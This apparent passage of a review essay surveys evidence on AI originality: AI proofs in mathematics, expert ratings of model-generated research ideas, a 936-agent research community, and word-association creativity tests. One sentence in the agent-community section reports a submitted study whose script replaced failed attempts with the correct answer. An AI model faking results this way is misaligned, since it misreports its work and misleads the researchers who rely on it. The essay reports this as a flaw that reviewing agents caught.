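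The success rate is harder to interpret, because it depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, offers a clearer measurement. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, without help and for no more than $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. This shows that a long list of successes can leave out many failures, but it doesn't contradict the October figures, because the October model was different and many of its results had no Lean proof.

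### How unusual the year was

The October release was the largest of several. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

A ranking by mentions measures how famous a problem is more than how deep it is. It favours problems with a name and a precise statement, which are also the easiest to give to a model. The same bias applies to the earlier years, so the comparison between periods is still fairly reliable.

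djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, so a system might find it by trying a great many candidates, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the 300 most mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's release the share was 21%, or 78 of 372. The two counts overlap, so they don't confirm each other independently, but neither supports the suspicion.

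### The exponent of matrix multiplication

*Matrix multiplication with exponent at most 9/4* is one of the October results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release. The exponent measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices. If a scheme multiplies two m × m grids of blocks using k block products, then using it repeatedly on larger and larger matrices gives:

exponent = log k / log m

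Strassen's scheme has m = 2 and k = 7, which gives an exponent of 2.807. AlphaEvolve's has m = 4 and k = 48, which lowers the exponent to 2.792. Theorists had already reached about 2.37 by other means. The table shows n raised to each exponent for n × n matrices with n = 10,000. It leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous for the methods with low exponents.

| Exponent | Method or bound | n^exponent |
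|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 1 trillion |
| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | 169 billion |
| 2.37 | Best known before October 2026 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's method | 1 billion |
| 2 | Number of entries in the answer | 100 million |

No method can have an exponent below 2, because the answer has n² entries. OpenAI's proof of November 2026, which Maier describes, shows that 9/4 is also a lower bound. Many researchers had expected better methods to eventually get arbitrarily close to 2.

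The October upper bound and the November lower bound require very different arguments. Showing that the exponent is at most 9/4 only requires describing schemes that reach that exponent or come arbitrarily close, and a search could in principle find some of them. Maier reports that outside researchers have since re-proved the October method, so the upper bound no longer depends on OpenAI's text alone. The November proof had to rule out every possible scheme, including those nobody has thought of. Proofs of this type usually identify a property that any efficient scheme must have and show that matrix multiplication lacks it. Earlier general arguments had shown only that the number of operations is at least a small multiple of n².

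Many researchers expected an exponent of 2, so the model can't have found the lower bound by repeating the prevailing opinion in its training data. Another October result concerns a problem that computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, about building quantum operations with the help of a classical source of information. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the model's positive answer is the opposite of what most specialists expected.

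### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The proof contains an object that a specialist called completely new.

Khot's conjecture can be illustrated with a thousand clocks and a list of rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the rules are compatible, satisfying them is easy, because you can set any clock and use the rules to work out the others. Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard as soon as a few rules conflict. If he is right and P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can tell a list in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied at once from a list in which at most 1% can, provided the clocks have enough hours on their dials.

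The conjecture matters because, if true, it limits how well fast methods can solve many other problems. Suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least about 88% of the maximum. If Khot is right, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage.

Researchers usually prove a problem hard by translating another hard problem into it. They encode each answer with so much redundancy that a checker can catch most false answers by comparing a few symbols. The standard code in earlier work was the *long code*, which records the reply to every possible yes-or-no question about a value. For the hour on a 12-hour clock, there are 2¹² = 4,096 such questions. A *noise test* then compares the replies to two nearly identical questions, such as "Is it 1, 4, 5 or 9?" and "Is it 1, 4 or 5?" If the clock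 shows 4, both replies are yes. A genuine code word passes almost every time, and most fakes fail much more often.

The model's proof uses a noise test on a different code from the long code and the more compact *short code*. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, described it to her husband, Aaronson, as "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it, and she still thinks there may be a proof with a more natural code.

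She sent these first impressions by text message on the night of the release. But few people know the existing codes better than she does, and the proof has a Lean certificate, so the strange construction apparently works.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for many values of s is the sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

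Here s is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. Mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite total. The extended function equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these points have a real part of exactly 1/2.

The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If no zero has a real part above some number θ, then the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is off by at most roughly x^θ. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The error in the estimate could be around 10²¹ if θ = 7/8, but only around 10¹² if θ = 1/2.

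The proof came after two large partial results. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but raised the proven share of zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release then included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region beside the line with real part 1, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI did not obtain this proof by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more than three hours of computing.

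On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checkers by the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). No readable version exists. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

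Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes another remark of his, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that Alpöge contributed more in the earlier stages, but it is unclear who had which idea. The decisive step could have come from either of them, which leaves the novelty of Claude's contribution uncertain.

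Nobody can yet judge the ideas in the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The proof may contain a new concept that will change number theory, or just an immense number of routine steps. Either way, the result is new in the historical sense.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that it is a proof, because they think a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value in proofs, but it doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. People can now rely on the theorem, even though they have learned very little from it.

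### New concepts or known tools

The quasi-Riemann proof is more useful for judging originality because, at 199 pages, it is short enough for people to read. Human experts have worked through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues tentatively repeat a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. The number theorist Frank Calegari was nonetheless astonished by the result, which he said "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH [the Riemann hypothesis]".

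Both reactions make sense, since a proof can combine familiar methods and still reach a result that nobody thought accessible. Roman Sauer found an example in his own work on manifolds, which are curved spaces of any number of dimensions. For some problems, he replaces the manifold with an object from ergodic theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Two solutions in the October release use this trick. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer calls them "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be further apart. He also mentions the saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. By that standard, the model works much as they do but has more tricks.

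Litt is less impressed by some of the results from before October. He says they have a "last mile" flavour, because a model finished a problem after other people had recently done deep work on it. He also observes that different groups keep finding the same things. Three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and at least two of them had used AI. If several systems reach the same proof independently, its ingredients were probably easy to find, although people have often made simultaneous discoveries too.

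Moshkovitz's view of the Unique Games proof is the clearest testimony that an AI proof introduced a new concept. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions also departs from earlier approaches. The question is whether an algorithm can tell, for any equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They hoped to extend this result to fractions by finding a certain type of formula that picks out the whole numbers among them, but nobody found one. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula, but it depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues described the proof.

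A more objective sign of a new idea is that other people can use it elsewhere. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, a colleague of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried to disprove Erdős's conjecture himself, credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". The model's disproof is a counterexample, so it also shows that finding one can take more than a fast search.

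This sign takes longer to appear when a paper is hard to read. A day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. Terence Tao has argued that mathematicians should now focus less on being the first to prove a result and more on digesting proofs, so that a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Much of the evidence about originality will have to come from digesting these proofs.

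In Boden's terms, most of these judgements describe a very high level of combinational or exploratory creativity. The new code might count as transformational if one sees it as a departure from a familiar family of codes rather than another member of it. Franceschelli and Musolesi asked for something like a new geometry or a new branch of mathematics, and none of the results is either.

### Who asks the questions

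People posed nearly all of these problems long before any model worked on them, and company staff decided which ones to attempt. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton, a mathematician who cares about more than a dozen problems on OpenAI's list, describes open problems as a resource that his community built up over decades or even centuries. He criticises OpenAI for not explaining how it selected the problems on its list. The selection matters for claims about novelty because anyone working on a famous problem starts with a precise statement, experts' judgement that it is worth solving, and a literature that records which approaches fail.

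Models already choose some of the problems they work on. Litt points out that anyone can ask a coding agent to pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work, and that people are publishing papers this way. But picking from existing conjectures is much easier than proposing one that will occupy other people for years. Claude's August result shows slightly more initiative, because Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and made progress on a related question, the share of zeros with real part 1/2. However, that share was already a standard measure of progress towards the hypothesis.

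Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, stresses that mathematicians also have to work out "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". The October release offers little evidence on whether models can do this, because it contains only answers. The Unique Games proof shows that a model can invent a mathematical object for a fixed purpose. Building a theory also requires deciding which objects deserve study before knowing what they will be useful for.

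Litt describes models that build theories and make conjectures as well as resolving them, but in an imagined future that begins in 2029. He wrote the scenario in August 2026, before the October release and the Riemann proof, and presented it as a story, not a forecast. Developers will find it harder to train models to make conjectures than to write proofs. Lean can check a proof within hours, but mathematicians took decades to find out how much of number theory depended on Riemann's conjecture.

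## Research ideas from AI, judged by working scientists

Computers can check proofs but can't reliably tell whether a research idea is worth pursuing, so researchers have asked working scientists to rate ideas from language models. Scientists have now rated about 30,000, most of them untested at the time, and ratings can change a great deal once somebody tries the idea.

### Ratings before and after the experiment

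In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared ideas from a language-model system with ideas from experts in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. They recruited over 100 researchers in the field to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing which were the AI's. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

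The AI system had an advantage over the experts because it had far more ideas to choose from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and removed duplicates. It then ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs competitors with similar records in each round, and reviewers saw the top-ranked ideas.

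In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 experts an idea from either a person or the AI system. The experts turned the ideas into finished projects, which reviewers rated. The table shows how the average ratings changed on a ten-point scale.

| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
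| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher on effectiveness than the human ideas (6.00 to 4.83). Afterwards they scored lower (4.13 to 4.78), but this difference was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

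Si and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the experts had spoiled the AI ideas by changing them. They point out that reviewers of an idea alone often have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. This explains the fall in effectiveness scores. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change how original an idea is. Perhaps a full paper made it easier for reviewers to recognise earlier work, in which case the ideas were less novel than they first seemed.

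### Puzzles from scientists' own papers

A much larger study asked scientists about the questions in their own recent papers, which they knew unusually well. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. About two-thirds of the preprints were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry. An earlier version of the study was titled *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

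The team left out the preprint server arXiv because AI developers routinely train on its full text, so a model might reproduce an author's hypothesis instead of generating its own. They also searched a sample of a public training corpus for 8,000 paragraphs from the servers they did use, and found no real matches. The sample was about 0.3% of the corpus, but it should have included about 27 of the paragraphs if the corpus contained all 8,000, so most were probably absent from the corpus. Companies that don't publish their training data may have trained on other sources.

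For each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing the hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each author rated five of these from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the author's willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, and after removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

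The models came from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, but not from Anthropic. Nineteen were ordinary chat models and seven were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The models the paper names, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, date from 2025, well before Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Today's frontier models all reason, so the seven reasoning models are the better guide to current performance.

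The authors knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they didn't rate any human hypotheses for comparison. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether AI ideas are better or worse than human ones. The survey is more informative about the kinds of ideas the models produce and which of them scientists like.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

A *substantive null hypothesis* predicts that an expected effect is absent, whereas a null hypothesis in statistics is often just a default that the researcher hopes to reject. For example, if most doctors believe that cold weather makes arthritis pain worse, a researcher might predict that it makes no difference. Such predictions matter because they can show where a theory stops working. In 1887, Michelson and Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none, a result that relativity later explained.

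Bao and colleagues found that human authors proposed a substantive null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models did so significantly less often. The models were more likely to propose one when the human authors had, but in 90.6% of these cases none of the models did. Giving the models the paper's whole introduction didn't close the gap, nor did using a system that could search the web.

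The team suspects that models propose few null hypotheses because their training data contains few. Scientists tend to publish only results that show an effect. Training that makes models agreeable could also contribute, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

The way the models answered may matter too. If a model correctly judges that each effect it considers has a one in ten chance of being absent, and it always proposes the most likely hypothesis, it will never propose a null. The human authors also had preliminary results and years of laboratory experience, which no prompt contained. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the models knew and how many guesses they had, rather than from an inability to think of nulls.

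Bao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose afterwards, more sharply in medicine, where researchers use AI more. AI advice could have caused this by steering researchers away from null hypotheses, or by leading them to larger datasets, which make null results rarer.

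### Varied ideas and familiar preferences

To measure how varied the hypotheses were, the team used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two hypotheses with lists u and v is:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Chat models tended to converge on similar hypotheses for the same paper, much as language models do in creative writing. Hypotheses from reasoning models varied more, and the team found no significant difference in variety between these and the human authors' hypotheses. The measure is coarse, so two hypotheses that propose the same mechanism for different genes may score as less similar than they are.

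Scientists preferred AI hypotheses that resembled their own work. The closer the resemblance, the more feasible and probable they thought a hypothesis was, and the less novel, but overall they were more willing to pursue it. An extra point for probability went with an increase of 0.31 in willingness, and an extra point for novelty with an increase of only 0.12. This preference is understandable, since a failed experiment can use up months of a biologist's time and much of a grant. But it means that even a model that generates highly original ideas might have little effect on research if scientists picked only its safest suggestions.

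Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable. They may have disliked the source or already had enough ideas of their own.

The same preferences could affect systems that tailor ideas to individual researchers. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, introduced SciMuse, which uses 58 million papers and a language model to suggest personalised projects. Over 100 research group leaders, from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated how interesting they found more than 4,400 of its ideas. Gu and Krenn used the ratings to predict which ideas would interest researchers, which could save scientists from reading hundreds of dull suggestions. However, an idea can be interesting without being new, and a system trained on such ratings may favour ideas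 close to its users' existing work.

### Why automated judges are a poor substitute

Asking scientists to judge ideas is slow and expensive. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, note that judging novelty by hand takes a lot of reading and is still subjective. Developers of automated research systems therefore often use language models as judges, and Bao and colleagues could test such judges against their expert ratings.

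Three models rated the ideas using the same instructions as the scientists. The best was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web, but no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation (0.35²). The models placed nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas very low scores. Telling the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

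The models also scored AI ideas higher than human ones. On novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. The corresponding averages from Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6.67 and 4.36. There are no expert ratings of the authors' hypotheses to compare with the models' scores, but those scores differ so much between the two models that at least one model must be unreliable.

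Simpler measures did no better. Some counted word sequences that were missing from the background text, and others measured how improbable the text was according to a language model. In a test on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, these measures picked the one a scientist had rated as more novel about half the time. Language models that compared the two hypotheses directly chose correctly 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the team rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

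Developers have trouble improving novelty metrics because they lack a reliable standard to test them against. Liu and Zhai (2026) point out in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* that researchers usually validate these metrics against citation counts or peer review scores. Both depend on much besides novelty. For example, a famous laboratory can attract citations for a routine paper.

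Training on expert ratings did help. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to give each hypothesis a score r. If A and B are two hypotheses, the model's predicted chance that a scientist rates A above B is:

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A leads by one point, for instance, it has a 73% chance. The trained model picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs. Human conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. The comparison is loose, since the reviewers judged whole papers and the model judged single hypotheses. The model has also learned current taste, so it may undervalue an idea whose importance becomes clear only later.

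Newer models still have difficulty with this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points either way. The human figure also depends on how the pairs were selected. The researchers had agreed very little at first, so Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. On a typical pair, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

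### A community of 936 agents

An idea's rating can mislead, so it helps to look at projects that AI systems carry out themselves. In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists*, which describes an experiment in which 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents for twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that people chose the research topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models, and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

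The agents reported many negative results, and only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. This is compatible with the shortage of null hypotheses in the survey, because agents can report that an experiment found nothing without having predicted it. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents wrongly treated it as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

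Two Gemini models then compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints, without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.08 points higher for how well their claims matched their evidence and 2.01 higher for rigour. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. If these judges favour AI ideas as the judges in the survey did, the human papers' true lead in novelty is larger. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results.

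Ahmad and colleagues found a much wider gap within continual learning, the agents' most popular topic, which is about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. They compared 125 of the agents' studies on the topic with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted.

| Measure | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 90% | 20% |
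| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and stopped there. The table probably exaggerates the difference, because conference reviewers had already rejected many human papers for offering nothing new, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies this way. The agents' community also gave as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so an agent had less reason to look for a fix. Still, the filtering would have to be very strong to explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

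The agents also tended to follow one another. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring, much as the maze robots got stuck in their dead end.

The agents were better at checking work than at extending it, provided they could read the code. An agent that edited a journal read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one submission, a script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Agents that reviewed only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation.

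### Choosing experiments

Good judgement in research also includes deciding which experiment to run next, and here the evidence is more favourable to AI. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, describes a test with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model acts as the researcher. It designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the results to design the next one. The coding agent is the same for every model, so a model can't win by programming better. The test measures how much computing the experiments use:

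multiplier = computing the human expert needed / computing the model needed

If an expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach the same score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

The human baseline came from 24 experts, at least two per task, and only the best attempt on each task counted. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. The model was therefore probably more efficient than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the improvement in their final scores has not sped up in the same way.

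TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can find one worth solving. The model can also use the result of each experiment to correct a bad guess. The reviewers in the 2024 study and the models that judged hypotheses from a description had no such feedback.

This difference supports the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues are testing this view by having frontier agents do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

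Automated reviewers can judge AI research very differently from working scientists. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) reports that a system of AI agents wrote papers that AI reviewers rated above human papers from leading conferences. The system's methods also consistently outperformed the best human-designed ones in experiments, which is stronger evidence because a measured improvement doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. But a method can beat the previous best without containing a new idea, as happened with AlphaEvolve's small improvements to mathematical records.

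The evidence for a chasm is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. To show that it is growing, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and have people judge the results. Most expert ratings so far are of models from 2025 or earlier. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve.

Carrying out a research idea can make judgements about it easier to check. A further step, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists as an open problem, is to feed experimental results back into the system so that it can improve its ideas. An experiment may take only hours in machine learning, but a clinical trial can take years in medicine, the field where scientists were most willing to pursue AI hypotheses.

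## Word-association and creative-writing tests

Expert ratings are expensive, but a program can't yet replace experts in judging research ideas. Psychologists have simpler creativity tests that a program can score instantly, and researchers have given these to dozens of language models.

### Naming unrelated words

The *Divergent Association Task*, or DAT, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. Proper nouns and technical terms don't count. A program takes the first seven valid words and looks up an embedding for each, based on which words tend to occur together in text. It then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair:

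DAT = 100 × the average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs

Suppose a list has only three words, "cat", "dog" and "thunder". If the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and thunder, and 0.2 for dog and thunder, the distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Their average is about 0.63, so the score is 63. Replacing "dog" with "treaty" might make all three distances 0.9 and raise the score to 90. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100. People with high scores tend to do well on other creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick.

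Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people from English-speaking countries. GPT-4 beat the human average. When the researchers raised its temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, it averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. But the top half of the people had a higher average score than any of the models, which dated from January 2023 to June 2025.

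That last comparison favours people. The researchers chose the top half by their scores on the same test, so they partly selected for lucky lists, whereas each model's average includes its bad lists. Testing the top scorers again would have shown how much of their lead was skill. The human average also depends on who takes part. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024), an early comparison, reported a human average of 76.95, while *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reported 80.86 among 26,585 people.

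Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. Larger models scored higher both on the DAT and when writing film summaries, but the gains shrank with size. The curve the team fitted to the DAT scores peaks at around 100 billion parameters and then falls. A curve of this type has to bend back somewhere, so the levelling off is more credible than the fall. The team used rough estimates for the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the pattern remained without those models.

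### Words that also have to fit

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database outscored every family of language models on the DAT, at every temperature. They used a different embedding from the standard one, which exaggerates the distance between rare words. The test measures novelty but not usefulness, so a novel but useless answer still scores well. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had checked that models score lower when asked simply for ten words. This shows that the models follow the instructions, but not that a high score requires creativity.

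Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed the Conditional Divergent Association Task, or CDAT, which adds a cue. The ten nouns must still differ from each other, but each must also be related to the cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a list that included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The novelty score works as in the DAT, and each word also gets a score for fit:

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + similarity between the word and the cue)

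A word with a similarity of 0.3 to the cue scores 130, while an unrelated word scores about 100. A model qualifies if its words fit the cues significantly better than random nouns do. All the models qualified, and the team then ranked them by novelty alone.

Small, fast models generally did better than the more advanced ones, which chose words that were less varied and closer to the cue. No family of models led on both measures. The smaller models were also closer in novelty to 11 people who tried the task.

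The evidence for this trade-off is stronger than the evidence that advanced models are less creative. A model's words can easily fit the cue better than random nouns do, and beyond that point a closer fit does not raise the score. The ranking therefore favours words that are only loosely connected to the cue. If the score multiplied novelty by appropriateness, the ranking might change.

Schapiro, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, found a trade-off between novelty and usefulness on an artificial task built to measure both. It persisted in models of up to 100 million parameters. They also found that, for a fixed amount of computing, a particular depth and width of network is best for creativity. They suggest that the same trade-off may explain why research ideas generated by AI seem novel but prove hard to carry out. Frontier models are far larger than those tested,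 so the trade-off may not be as strong in them.

### Original answers that are all alike

The DAT compares words only within a single list, so a model that gave the same excellent list 500 times would score as well as one that gave 500 different, equally good lists.

Real models come close to the first case. In the data from Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, and GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of lists. One list from GPT-4 may seem inventive, but a thousand people who ask for one will get many of the same words. A higher temperature reduced the repetition.

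Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same problem in ordinary requests. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, and used 100 to test more than 70 models. Each model answered each question 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models each wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

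For scale, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and vocabulary. They found a median similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The table shows how many pairs of answers to the same question exceed each of two similarity levels. Its first row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

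| Pairs of answers to the same question | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, as sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as sorted by their embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. That does not explain all of it, since the share of pairs scoring above 0.8 is two to three times as high among all pairs as among pairs with different ideas.

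Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. These corrected figures still show little variety. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

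The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of human answers to the same questions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human answers might be repetitive too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Until someone collects metaphors that people wrote themselves, the DAT word counts are better evidence that models are more repetitive than people, because 100,000 people did the same task as the models.

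Changing the prompt can make answers somewhat less repetitive. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### The role of post-training

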